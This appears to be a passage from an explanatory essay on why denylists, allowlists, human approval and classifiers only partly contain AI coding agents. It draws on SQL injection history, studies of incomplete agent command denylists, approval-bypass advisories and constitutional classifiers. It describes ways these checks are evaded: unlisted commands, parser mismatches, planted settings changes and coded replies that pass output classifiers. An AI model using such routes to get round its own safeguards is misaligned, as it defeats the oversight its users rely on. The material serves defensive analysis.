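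### Fixing the structure before the data arrives

For databases, the lasting answer was to stop pasting. With a parameterised query, the search for O'Brien goes like this:

1. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder where the surname will go.
2. The database reads this command and works out its structure: search the customer table, compare the surname column with one value, return the matching rows.
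3. The program sends the surname separately, as a value for the placeholder.
4. The database compares that value with the surnames in the table.

The database has already read its instructions when the stranger's text arrives, so it treats an apostrophe in that text as a character to compare. If an attacker enters a whole database command as a surname, the database searches for a customer with that surname and finds none.

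This procedure gives the same protection whatever the text contains. It doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so there is no list to keep up to date, and rewording doesn't help the attacker. It also removes the false positives. O'Brien can sign in, and so could a customer whose surname is an SQL keyword.

Parameterised queries have limits. A placeholder can stand for a value, such as a name or a date, but not for the name of a table or column. If visitors can choose which column to sort by, the programmer has to check their choice against a list of permitted columns. Programmers must also use parameterised queries every time. Many libraries write them automatically but also accept handwritten commands, and one careless command is enough to bring the flaw back.

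A parameterised query also controls only what the database treats as an instruction. If the shop lets any visitor look up any customer, the query will still return records to people who shouldn't see them. Preventing that requires a different protection, such as a database account that can read only what the page needs, and the standard advice is to use both.

### Two readers of the same text

In 2005, the security researchers Robert Hansen and Meredith Patterson began developing a general account of such failures, later known as language-theoretic security. It starts from the fact that any program that accepts input has to parse it. Parsing means working out the input's structure, such as where a name ends, which parts are tags, and what counts as a command. The input then steers what the program does next, so a document or a web form is in effect a small program written by whoever sent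 it.

A filter placed in front of that program has to parse the same input, usually with different and simpler code. If the two parse it differently, an attacker can look for text that is harmless as the filter parses it but harmful as the program parses it. Researchers in this field call this difference a parser differential.

In most of the failures above, the filter interpreted text differently from the program that received it. The webmail filters treated an address field as plain text, but the browser treated it as part of a page that could contain scripts. Yahoo's filter made the reverse error when it treated the "eval" in "medieval" as a command, though a browser would have treated the word as ordinary text. Magic quotes escaped all text as if it were going into a quoted string in one kind of database.

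The disagreement can be very small. In 2013, researchers reported a flaw in how Android phones checked that nobody had tampered with an app. An app arrives as an archive of files, and the archive format didn't rule out two files with the same name. When an archive contained two such files, the code that checked the signature read one and the code that installed the app used the other, although each piece of code was reasonable on its own.

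Language-theoretic security offers two remedies. The first is to make the input format simple enough that two parsers can be shown to agree, or to have both programs use the same parser. The second is to parse the input completely before acting on any of it, and to reject whatever doesn't fit the specification. Both require a specification of valid input. SQL has one, and so do web pages, though theirs is long and browsers accept many pages that violate it.

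A keyword filter on prompts is an extreme case of a filter interpreting input differently from the system it protects, because English has no formal specification that both could follow. The filter splits text into strings and compares them with a list, while the language model responds to grammar, context, hints and spelling mistakes, following rules that nobody has written down. An agent adds more chances for a mismatch, since a command line or a database will parse the model's output in its own way.

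### How long the change took

Java's standard database library already had parameterised queries in 1997, a year before the *Phrack* article. Most PHP programmers used MySQL, but PHP's original MySQL functions didn't support parameterised queries, and a replacement that did came only with PHP 5 in 2004. For much of that time, PHP attracted more beginners than any other language and gave them magic quotes by default, while parameterised queries, the real fix, were hard for them to get.

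There was also little pressure to fix SQL injection at first. Tom Cross, who managed a security research group at IBM, told eWeek in 2009 that criminals had learned to exploit it broadly only in the previous 12 to 18 months. So for nearly ten years, a site could be vulnerable and suffer no consequences. David C puts the peak of the attacks at around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had dealt with the flaw. He attributes the later improvement to better defaults and approaches, which followed a decade of break-ins and leaks.

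Sources differ on how much SQL injection has declined. David C considers it rare in websites today. The OWASP foundation's ranking of the main security risks to web applications placed injection flaws first in 2013, third in 2021 and fifth in 2025. Motherboard had described them as repeatedly ranking first. The ranking compares risks with one another and its categories have changed, so a lower place doesn't prove that there are fewer flaws. OWASP's 2021 data measure how common the flaws are more directly. The kinds of injection flaw it counted, which include more than SQL injection, turned up in at most 19% of the applications tested for them, and in about 3% on average.

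Other counts look worse. SQL injection rose to second place, behind cross-site scripting, in the 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses from the American research organisation MITRE. The list draws on newly reported flaws in all kinds of software, including obscure products, so SQL injection can still rank high even if most large websites are now safe. Attackers have also used it against large companies, stealing customers' personal data from the British telecommunications company TalkTalk in 2015, seventeen years after Forristal's article. In March 2024, after attackers had used an SQL injection flaw in a file-transfer product to reach thousands of organisations, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint alert. They complained that manufacturers were still shipping software with this defect even though a fix had been available for two decades.

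## Why do lists of forbidden commands stay incomplete?

An agent often works with files through a shell, such as Bash, a common one on Linux. A shell is a program that reads a line of text and starts the other programs it calls for. The software around the model compares each command with the text patterns on its denylist before passing it to the shell. A harmful command can get through because the shell changes the text afterwards, or because the command uses a program that nobody thought to list. Web programmers ran into the shell's rewriting in the 1990s. In June 2026, Chen and Lin were the first to systematically measure how many programs the lists leave out.

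### What the shell does before anything runs

GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page of the Bash manual, sets out what happens to a command line:

1. The shell reads the line.
2. It splits the line into words and operators, following rules about quotation marks.
3. It groups these into commands.
4. It expands them, which means replacing certain parts with other text.
5. It arranges where the input comes from and where the output goes, and removes those directions from the command.
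6. It starts the program with the words that remain.

The expansion in step 4 causes most of the trouble for a filter. Suppose a folder holds three PDF invoices, and a user types a command with a wildcard that stands for every file ending in "pdf". The shell replaces the wildcard with the three file names before it starts the program, so the program never receives the wildcard. GNU's *Shell Expansions* lists seven kinds of replacement. One swaps a variable's name for its value, and another runs a command and puts its output into the line.

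So a filter that checks the line before step 1 may be checking different text from what the program receives. Web filters had the same parser mismatch, but shell commands are harder to check because some replacements depend on things outside the line, such as the contents of a folder or another program's output. Even a filter that implemented every shell rule couldn't always determine the final text in advance.

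Developers can close some of these gaps. Anthropic's Claude Code splits a line that joins several commands and applies its prohibitions to each part. It also strips some common prefixes that only start another program, and it won't treat a command as read-only unless it can fully parse it. But Claude Code's documentation warns that a rule about a command covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A survey by the security company Adversa AI found gaps in the command checks of 10 out of 11 popular open-source agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

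If a rule forbids the shell tool as a whole, Claude Code removes the tool from what the model is given, so there is no command text to check and no way to evade the rule by rewording a command. But the agent can then no longer run commands, which is most of what a programmer wants it for.

### A list that lacked one character

In the mid-1990s, two widely used web servers, NCSA and Apache, came with an example program called phf, which let visitors search a directory of people from a web page. It pasted the visitor's search terms into a command line and gave the line to a shell. The programmers knew this was risky, so they wrote a routine to escape twenty characters that have a special meaning in the shell, including the semicolon, which separates commands.

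A line break also separates commands, but the list didn't include it. A visitor could therefore send the shell a command of their own by putting it after a line break.

Jennifer Myers described the problem on Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, on February 5, 1996. She had noticed the same omission in *Safe CGI Programming* (1995), a guide to writing such programs, and said she had never seen the line break on any list of characters to filter. Programmers who take their lists from one another's guides and example code are likely to leave out the same characters, and combining lists that share an omission doesn't fix it.

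Myers suggested adding the character to the list. Dave Andersen (1996) answered the same day that this would certainly close the hole but would perpetuate the mistake behind it. The next morning Fred Cohen (1996) called the whole approach "exactly the wrong way" to provide security, and proposed keeping only the symbols known to be safe.

The official repair followed Myers. NCSA's patch added one character to the list. In March, Australia's computer emergency team issued an advisory, which CERT/CC (1996) reprinted because attackers were already using the flaw. An April update corrected the advisory's claim that the flaw was in the example programs and not in the web server. A second file, used to build NCSA's server, contained an identical copy of the routine. CERT/CC's *phf CGI Script fails to guard against newline characters* (2001) records that attackers exploited phf widely in 1996 and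 1997, so much of the damage came after the patch was available. Sites could have avoided it by deleting phf, which the server didn't need.

### Permitted characters, and doing without the shell

By November 1997, CERT/CC had come to agree with Cohen. Its *Sanitizing User-Supplied Data in CGI Scripts* (1997) described removing known bad characters as common but inadvisable, because the programmer has to predict every possible input. It recommended listing the acceptable characters instead and replacing everything else with an underscore. The set of valid inputs is usually small and well defined, and an omission from the list affects only harmless text, as with an allowlist of web page tags.

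A list of permitted characters is easier to get right, but CERT/CC's own example shows that mistakes still happen. Greg Bacon (1997) pointed out the day after publication that the sample code let through three characters its author hadn't meant to permit. The author had misunderstood how the programming language treats backslashes inside quotation marks, so the list in the running program differed from the list on the page. CERT/CC published a correction the following day. Such a list can also alter harmless input. The corrected sample permits letters, digits and a few punctuation marks but no apostrophe, so it would turn O'Brien into O_Brien.

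The 1996 advisory had already named a more secure approach, which was to avoid library calls that involve a shell. A program can instead ask the operating system directly to start another program, passing that program's name and its arguments (the extra words it is given, such as a file name or a surname) as separate items. No shell reads the surname, so a semicolon or line break in it is just another character, as it would be in a parameterised query. Developers then no longer need a list of the shell's special characters, though some risk remains because the program that receives an argument may treat some values as options.

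That remedy suits a web form better than an agent. The programmer of a directory search decides in advance which program will run, and the stranger supplies only a name. With a coding agent, the model chooses both the program and its arguments. Passing the arguments separately ensures that the computer runs exactly what the model specified, even if it is harmful, so somebody still has to decide which programs are acceptable.

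### Enumerating badness

Marcus Ranum's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) made the general case against denylists. Ranum, who had written a firewall product in the 1990s, listed "default permit" first. Under this approach, early network managers switched off three or so services they knew to be dangerous and let all other traffic in. Whenever someone found a weakness in another service, the managers had to learn of it and block that service before an attacker exploited it.

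Ranum called the second idea "enumerating badness", which means keeping a list of every known bad thing. He wrote that this made some sense when there were about 15 well-known ways to break into a network and one person could think about each of them. By 2005 a typical antivirus program listed more than 75,000 viruses, and analysts estimated that 200 to 700 new threats appeared each month. Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer. Allowing only those 30 would have required a list 2,500 times shorter than the list of viruses, and would also have stopped viruses that nobody had discovered yet.

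He said executives usually objected that their networks were far too complicated for anyone to list what was legitimate. He replied that a chief technology officer who doesn't know what the technology is doing has a bigger problem. That reply is a bit glib, but he also cited a banking website where he had persuaded the client to divert every request that didn't match a complete list of well-formed addresses, and he said the site had stood up well since. He considered listing the good things an improvement on listing the bad ones, but not an ideal.

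The arithmetic works only if the good list is short. It was short for Ranum's computer and is short for many websites, but people value an agent partly because it puts together commands they wouldn't have thought of. Commands also differ from viruses because many are useful or disastrous depending on which file they act on. An antivirus company can add a virus to its list without inconveniencing anyone, since nobody needs a virus, but the author of a denylist may know about a dangerous command and still leave it off because people need it.

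### Six rules for one kind of file

Chen and Lin use a real denylist from an open-source project as their running example. Each of its six rules names a familiar program for viewing or searching text and blocks it when the command mentions a file with ".env" in its name. Programmers often keep passwords and access keys in such files, so the rules are clearly meant to stop the agent from displaying them.

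To say what is wrong with the list, Chen and Lin define an operation by its effect. An operation $o$ takes a part of the computer, such as its file system, from one state to another. Two programs that work quite differently inside perform the same operation if they leave the same result behind. Let $C_h$ be the commands available on a computer $h$, and let $A^n$ be the possible arguments. They write $c \vdash_{h,a} o$ when command $c$ with arguments $a$ performs the operation, and $c \lhd_a L$ when the denylist $L$ blocks that command with those arguments. A list blocks an operation, written $o \lhd_h L$, if it blocks at least one way of performing it. It blocks the operation incompletely if

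$$o \lhd_h L \;\wedge\; \exists\, c \in C_h,\ a \in A^n:\ (c \vdash_{h,a} o) \wedge \neg (c \lhd_a L)$$

In words, the list stops at least one way of doing the thing and leaves at least one other way open.

In the example, the operation is printing the contents of an ".env" file. The six rules stop six programs from doing this, so the first half of the condition holds. A Linux system has many other programs that can print a file's contents, including some built mainly for other jobs, and the rules don't cover them. The second half holds too. None of the other programs has or needs a flaw, since each is doing something it was designed to do.

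To keep the count fair, Chen and Lin count a gap only when the list fails to block an operation its author wanted to block. The list also lets the agent read a project's introductory notes, but that isn't counted because the author presumably doesn't mind. Blocking an operation completely is difficult because the rules must catch every command that performs it, with every possible argument.

Even specialists miss dangerous commands when they write these lists. Claude Code has a built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code, such as programming-language interpreters and other shells. In automatic mode, Claude Code sends these commands to a classifier even if the user's allowlist permits them. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard program, present on all common Linux systems, that can also run arbitrary code. They reported the omission to Anthropic.

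### How incomplete real lists are

Chen and Lin then collected 1,709 denylists from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of these lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for an agent called OpenCode and 136 for OpenAI's Codex. Together they contained 13,332 rules, or about eight per list.

For every command on a test computer, a language model read the documentation and proposed which of seven file operations the command could perform on its own. The researchers' software then ran each proposed command in a sandbox with a newly created test file and checked the result. A command proposed for reading files had to output a random marker stored in the test file, and a command proposed for deleting files had to remove the file. When a proposal failed, the model received the error message and could try again, up to five times. The researchers used the same procedure to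 determine which operations each denylist blocked, and the software then looked for commands that performed one of those operations without matching any rule.

Among the lists that blocked a given operation at all, between 69.0% and 98.6% failed to block at least one command that performs it, depending on the operation. A model proposed these commands, and each counted as a gap only if it worked in the sandbox. The percentages are more likely to be too low than too high, since the model may have missed some commands that would have worked.

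The researchers also counted what the authors would have to add:

| Operation | Fewest additions needed | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change a file's permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change a file's owner | 7 | 11 | 12 |

Even the most thorough of the incomplete lists for blocking reading still lacked 200 entries. The six-rule list is typical in this respect. More lists tried to block deletion than any other operation, yet they would need 54 more entries on average to block it completely. Permission changes are easier to block because few commands make them, and a patient author could list them all in an afternoon. The fewer ways an operating system offers to do something, the more likely a list is to cover them all, and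 this matters far more than how carefully the author wrote the list.

Popular projects did a little better. Projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks) had the lowest rate of incomplete blocking for four of the seven operations, although it never fell below 44.4%. The sample included only 11 such projects, so this is weak evidence about whether a list improves when more people see it.

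The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use. A developer could run a similar search to find the gaps in a list, but so could an attacker. The lists are often public, because projects store them alongside their code.

### Why authors leave commands out

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the gaps. The first was that list writers don't know about the commands they omit. Chen and Lin used figures from Debian, a version of Linux, to rank commands by how many of its users have them. They then estimated how a command's chance of slipping past a list changed with its rank. Less popular commands were more likely to slip past for every operation except deletion, where popularity made almost no difference. Popularity is only a stand-in for what a list writer knows, but the explanation is plausible because people list the programs they use.

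Another possible explanation is that list authors leave out multi-purpose commands on purpose, because blocking them would interfere with ordinary work. Commands that could perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists each, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. Chen and Lin treat this as confirmation, but it shows only that multi-purpose commands are a large part of the problem, not that anyone omitted them deliberately. Their analysis added up the results across operations, so a command that can read, write and copy had three chances to get past each list, while a command that can only read had one. Some difference would appear even if list authors chose entries without considering convenience.

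They rejected the idea that lists miss commands because those commands have hidden capabilities, which a list's author couldn't be expected to guess from a program's apparent purpose. They tested this with volunteer-written summaries of each command's most common uses. Among commands whose summary mentioned the operation in question, 40.1% were working gaps in at least one list, compared with 5.7% of the others. If hidden capabilities were the main cause, the second figure should have been higher than the first.

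This shows that many of the omissions could have been spotted from the command summaries, which reflects poorly on the authors. It is harder to tell from the percentages whether most of them could. Suppose 50 commands had a summary that mentioned reading files and 1,000 didn't. Then 40.1% of the first group would be 20 commands, and 5.7% of the second would be 57. If most commands fall in the second group, capabilities that the summaries don't mention could still account for a fair share of the omissions.

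When a list omits commands its author didn't know about, the gap is easy to fix, since a model can search the documentation and propose additions. Multi-purpose commands are harder to handle, because blocking one also takes something useful away from the agent. The author faces the same trade-off between misses and false positives as with keyword filters, and has to make it for a couple of hundred entries. The list also goes out of date, as denylists of web page tags do, because new software brings new commands.

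At least one company has moved away from this kind of list. In July 2025 a user of the coding tool Cursor reported on its forum that the agent had deleted a file without permission. The reply in the thread, *Executes commands without permission*, asked the user to compare the commands with the allowlist and noted that the "denylist is being deprecated".

### How far the figures reach

The study covers seven operations on files. It leaves out the network, so its results don't show how well lists stop an agent from sending a password to a stranger, which is often what an attacker wants. All the tests ran on one system, Debian 13.5 with its standard programs. A stripped-down server would offer fewer alternatives, and a developer's laptop with more programs installed would probably offer more. The repair figures are best treated as rough estimates. The comparison of multi-purpose and single-purpose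 commands included 144 commands, fewer than the 217 additions that reading alone is supposed to need, so Chen and Lin must have made the two counts somewhat differently.

Chen and Lin's biggest assumption is that anyone who blocks one way of performing an operation wants to block all of them. They didn't ask the people who wrote the lists. They inferred it, reasoning that list writers rarely forget an operation entirely and have reason to keep their lists short. The assumption seems right for the ".env" rules but is less convincing for deletion. Somebody who forbids the command that wipes an entire disk may be content for the agent to delete a temporary file by other means.

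UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* describe the instructor's own configuration, which lets the agent run any shell command without asking, except for about 20 prohibitions on well-known disasters. The slides call these "guardrails against accidents" and acknowledge that they can't block commands they don't match. The instructor also relies on other habits, such as keeping copies of all important work elsewhere. The list would almost certainly count as incomplete by Chen and Lin's definition, but it does what the instructor wants. The slides advise students not to start with a configuration this loose.

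Chen and Lin assume an adversary who knows every rule and can dictate the commands that the agent proposes, for example through prompt injection. They also assume that the software matches its rules perfectly, so their figures don't include any additional failures caused by the shell rewriting commands. Under those conditions, an incomplete list offers no real protection against the operation it is meant to block. An omitted command doesn't necessarily run, since an agent may refer unlisted commands to the user or a classifier, but Chen and Lin argue that users approve so many requests that the denylist has to provide most of the protection.

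### Rules that no command pattern can express

Many prohibitions can't be written down as commands. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, in which developers tell the agent in ordinary English how to behave. A language model picked out 870 security rules, and two security practitioners independently checked a sample. Only about 4 to 16% of the rules had a built-in control that could enforce them, depending on how exact the match had to be. The controls included sandbox settings as well as lists of commands, so the share that a denylist alone could enforce may be smaller. The search relied on words such as "must" and "never" and found about two-thirds of the eligible rules, so the percentage could differ for the rest.

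One file in the sample forbade the agent to run a particular command that handles stored credentials, which a single line in a denylist would block. The same file said never to commit secrets or tokens, meaning save them into the project's shared history. A coding agent commits work all day with the same command, and whether a commit breaks the rule depends on what is in the files. Claude Code's built-in rules can match commands and file paths but can't search the committed content for a password, though a developer could add a separate scanner for that. Nothing in the instruction file shows that the built-in rules can enforce the first instruction but not the second.

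## Are lists of permitted commands and human approval safer?

Developers who can't list everything an agent mustn't do can instead list what it may do and have a person decide about the rest. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) made a case for this approach in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of their eight design principles for protection was fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless somebody has given a reason to permit it.

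In a large system, whoever writes the list will almost certainly forget something. As with web page tags, an omission from an allowlist blocks only something harmless, and a user who is refused will complain until somebody fixes it. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that an omission from a denylist can go unnoticed, because in normal use hardly anyone tries to do what they shouldn't.

A denylist allows any command it omits, and the ones that Chen and Lin tested omitted about 200 file-reading commands. An allowlist with the same omissions would only make the agent ask before using those commands, which would seldom happen because few tasks need them. In Claude Code's manual mode, Anthropic likewise requires approval by default for any command that matches no rule.

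### Where a short list is enough

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer customers' questions about deliveries. The agent needs only one tool, which takes an order number and returns the parcel's status, so the allowlist has one entry. The program can check that the input is a number of the right length. If hidden text takes over the model, the most it can do with the tool is look up parcels. The tool still has to check that the order belongs to the customer who is asking, but the shop's programmers can write that check once and test it.

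The folder-tidying agent's list could be almost as short: list files, open them, create subfolders, and move things within the folder. Leaving out deletion would have saved those fourteen old files. The move tool must also be unable to overwrite existing files, because overwriting a file can have the same effect as deleting it.

These lists work because each tool does one thing and the developer has limited its inputs. Vendors seem to agree that this is the right use. Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends its allowlist mode to people who want predictable behaviour with "a small set of trusted repeat actions".

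### When a permitted program can do many things

A coding agent needs more general tools. It runs tests, installs packages written by other people, and often writes a short program to solve a problem. To run that program, it needs an interpreter, which runs whatever code it is given. Putting an interpreter on the allowlist therefore lets the agent do nearly anything the user's account can do.

Claude Code's automatic mode ignores rules this broad but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. It identifies the broad rules using the built-in list that Chen and Lin found to be incomplete, so the allowlist depends on a denylist.

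The user can permit a program only with particular arguments, which helps a great deal if the arguments never change. But even a fixed command may depend on files that the list doesn't cover. Roo Code, another coding agent, came with a default list of commands that ran without a prompt once the user turned on automatic approval. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-58374* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the list included a standard command for installing packages, which could run scripts supplied by the project. Someone who had tampered with the project could therefore control what the permitted command did.

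Settings can have the same effect as files. Docker, which sells sandboxes, reports that the security company Pillar Security disclosed a flaw in Cursor in January 2026. By its account, the flaw let planted text change settings without prompting the user, so that a harmless command the user then approved did something else.

Permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden result. An office agent may have good reason both to open the salary spreadsheet and to email people outside the company. If a program checks each action separately against the list, it will let the agent email the salaries to a stranger. Reviewing every combination in advance is impractical, because even 20 permitted actions allow 8,000 different sequences of three. A developer can forbid particular combinations, such as sending anything outside the company after opening a private file, but the program then has to track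 what the agent has read.

### Restricted shells

Unix administrators ran into most of these problems long before AI agents existed. A restricted shell is a version of the ordinary shell for users the administrator doesn't fully trust, such as guests. It typically stops them from changing folders, choosing where the shell looks for programs, or running a program by giving its location. In effect, this leaves them with an allowlist of programs the administrator has made available.

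The weak point was usually a program on the list. Many text editors and file viewers can start other programs, which is convenient for ordinary users. If one of them can start an unrestricted shell, the restrictions no longer apply. An editor that does this is working as designed, and the administrator may have permitted it because guests needed to edit a file.

The Bash manual describes restricted mode as only one part of a restricted environment. It advises administrators to permit only a few commands that they have checked, watch for any that can start a shell, and clear settings that change how commands behave. It also says that modern systems offer more secure methods, such as containers. A guest account with three or four programs can meet these conditions, but a coding agent can't easily do so because it's supposed to run scripts and start other programs all day.

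### The confused deputy

An allowlist can also fail when a program uses its permission for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about this from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in the company's own folder, so the company had given it permission to write to that folder.

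The billing records were in the same folder. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file told the compiler to write the debugging notes to it. The compiler had permission to write in that folder, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy considered checks that might have prevented this. The compiler could have rejected any request to write a customer's notes in the company's folder, but someone with proper access might have had a legitimate reason to put them there. It could have blocked the billing file by name, but the folder held other sensitive files, and a list of blocked names would have needed updating whenever the company added another. The rules for opening a file already contained at least fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each added permission created security problems in programs that had been secure, while further restrictions broke programs that had worked.

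Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using. He proposed capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and carry permission to use it. The company would give the compiler a token for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging notes. A customer with no token for the billing file couldn't have directed the notes there.

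An agent on a programmer's computer is in much the same position as the compiler. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* warns that agents running locally have direct access to the computer's resources, without a container to isolate them. These agents act with the user's authority while reading text from strangers. If planted text gets an agent to email a file, the mail program receives a valid request from the user's own account. An allowlist of actions doesn't record who wanted the action, so it can't distinguish this email from one the user asked for.

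Saltzer and Schroeder had already written that checking every access properly requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. One of the compiler's two file names was built in by its programmers and the other was typed by the customer, so a better design could keep them apart, but a language model gets the user's request and the stranger's text in one prompt.

### What went wrong in October 2026

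Between October 13 and 16, 2026, five security advisories appeared about coding agents and a toolkit for building agents. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten*, found that in all five, the software decided whether something could run without asking the user for approval by checking something other than what then ran.

Two of the flaws affected the lists of permitted commands in Mistral Vibe and Roo Code. Both products parsed a command before checking it against the list and could interpret it differently from the shell, so a forbidden command could pass as a permitted one. The same kind of parser mismatch defeated earlier web filters.

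JetBrains' Junie and Z.ai's ZCode could start helper programs named in a project's own files without asking for approval. With ZCode, opening the project was enough to start them. The remaining flaw was in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents in Python. It passed a session's identifier to another program without checking it, and that program could treat a malicious identifier as an option. Only applications that accepted these identifiers from outsiders were vulnerable.

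These were programming errors, which developers can fix. Anthropic repaired its toolkit in July and Mistral repaired Vibe in September, well before the advisories appeared. Roo Code won't be repaired because its developers abandoned the project in May, though people can still install and run it. The errors are weaker evidence against allowlists than the problem with interpreters and package installers, which remains even if the matching is perfect.

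But such errors keep turning up. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Wiz had found another way to bypass the approval step.

Cursor doesn't promise that a command permitted by its allowlist will be harmless. In October 2025, its *Agent Security* page said that the company did not consider the allowlist "a security control", and by May 2026 Cursor was calling it "not a security guarantee". The current page describes all the modes for running commands without a prompt, from the simple allowlist to a classifier, as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Users can still count on the allowlist to treat the same command the same way each time, which is useful.

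### How the list grows

Allowlists usually grow. When an agent asks to run a command, the user can often choose not to be asked again, and each such choice adds a rule. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended scepticism towards any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, which is what an "always allow" rule does. The user approves a command given the project's current files, but the rule still applies a month later, when those files may have changed.

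Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written at least one rule permitting shell commands. 5% permitted any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters that allow almost as much. If these are percentages of all active users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a dangerously broad one. 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

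The people who wrote these rules probably didn't mean to permit everything. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that users make mistakes when they have to translate what they want to protect into a very different language. A programmer who is tired of approval prompts may be thinking "let it run my scripts", but the easiest rule to write permits any script, including one the agent has just written.

### What an approval rate can show

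Human approval is supposed to cover whatever the list doesn't. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93% in Claude Code, and later 97%. Chen and Lin take the 93% figure to mean that users tend to approve anything without thinking.

Users may approve requests carelessly, but a high approval rate can't establish this, because most requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful user refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless ones that would have wasted time. A careless user refuses only 1 of the dangerous requests and 29 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of requests. A user who refused only the 10 dangerous requests would approve 99%, more than the careless user.

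Anthropic also compares permission requests with plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before starting. Users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they don't click "yes" to everything. But the comparison is imperfect, because people can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, while there is often little to object to in a command that lists the files in a folder.

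Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts by showing them a request they should refuse. The participants were 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if they approved it.

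Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. But fatigue within the session can't be the main reason so few testers refused the dangerous command, because about five in six approved it even when it came early. They may have been in the habit of approving commands in their ordinary work, not understood this one, or cared less because the files weren't theirs. Anthropic also had an interest in people doing badly, because it was arguing for its classifier, which it reports caught 89% of the same commands. People are probably more careful with their own files, but the study can't measure how much more.

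Human approval worked better in Yan's simulated day, where participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the excess ones. They had few decisions to make, all about things an ordinary person can judge. The participants, tasks and dangers all differed from Anthropic's, so the gap between 60% and 13.6% can't be attributed to any one difference. It is consistent with the idea that people review better when there are few requests and they can tell what each one will do.

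Careful review also takes time. Anthropic estimates that prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 30 seconds each, 200 prompts would take an hour and 40 minutes, about a fifth of the working day. That may help explain why some of the developers in Salerno and colleagues' survey had grown less careful.

Even a user who reads every word of an approval prompt can approve something harmful. In the Cursor case from January, the prompt was accurate, the command was harmless by itself, and nothing on the screen showed that the settings had changed. In other cases there is nobody to ask. Claude Code normally asks before it uses helper programs that come with a project, but Cornelißen notes that it loads them without asking when it runs unattended.

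Vendors have started to make their agents ask users for approval less often. In May 2026, Cursor stopped offering new users a mode that asks about every action, although they can get the same behaviour by leaving the allowlist empty. Cursor also has a protection that requires approval before the agent deletes files, even in a mode that would otherwise run the command automatically. Anthropic still tells users to review its agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

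## Can a classifier that reads the output catch what lists miss?

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced a system for blocking dangerous answers, uses recipes for mustard and mustard gas as an example of what a classifier should be able to tell apart. A keyword filter could separate the two by listing "mustard gas" instead of "mustard", but it would still miss an answer that described the gas without naming it. A classifier might catch that answer because it learns from examples what dangerous answers have in common.

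### How a classifier learns

Anthropic built the system to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the training:

1. The researchers write a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For instance, it permits explaining school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.
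2. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, with harmless and harmful answers.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The researchers train another language model to predict which examples are harmful. They mix in a large pool of ordinary requests so that it learns to leave those alone.

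The third step is the main reason a classifier differs from a word list. If twenty versions of a request in several languages all have the label "harmful", a model can't predict the labels by memorising one spelling, so it has to rely on what the versions share, which is mostly their meaning. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally improved as they added more kinds of rewriting.

One classifier checked the user's input and another checked the output while the model was still writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. The system cut the reply off at the first token $t$ where

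$$p(\text{harmful} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) > \tau$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_t$ is the reply so far, and $\tau$ is a threshold chosen by the developer.

The researchers tested the system's parts on a sample of prompts from red-teaming, in which people had attacked the system to test it. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only 16% of these prompts, probably because the attackers had reworded many questions until little harm was left in them.

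### Harm that shows only beside the question

A classifier that reads only the output depends on the reply's meaning being clear without the request. Attackers got round this by defining a code in the request and having the model answer in it. In one case, the model referred to chemical reagents as food flavourings, so the reply on its own seemed to be about cooking.

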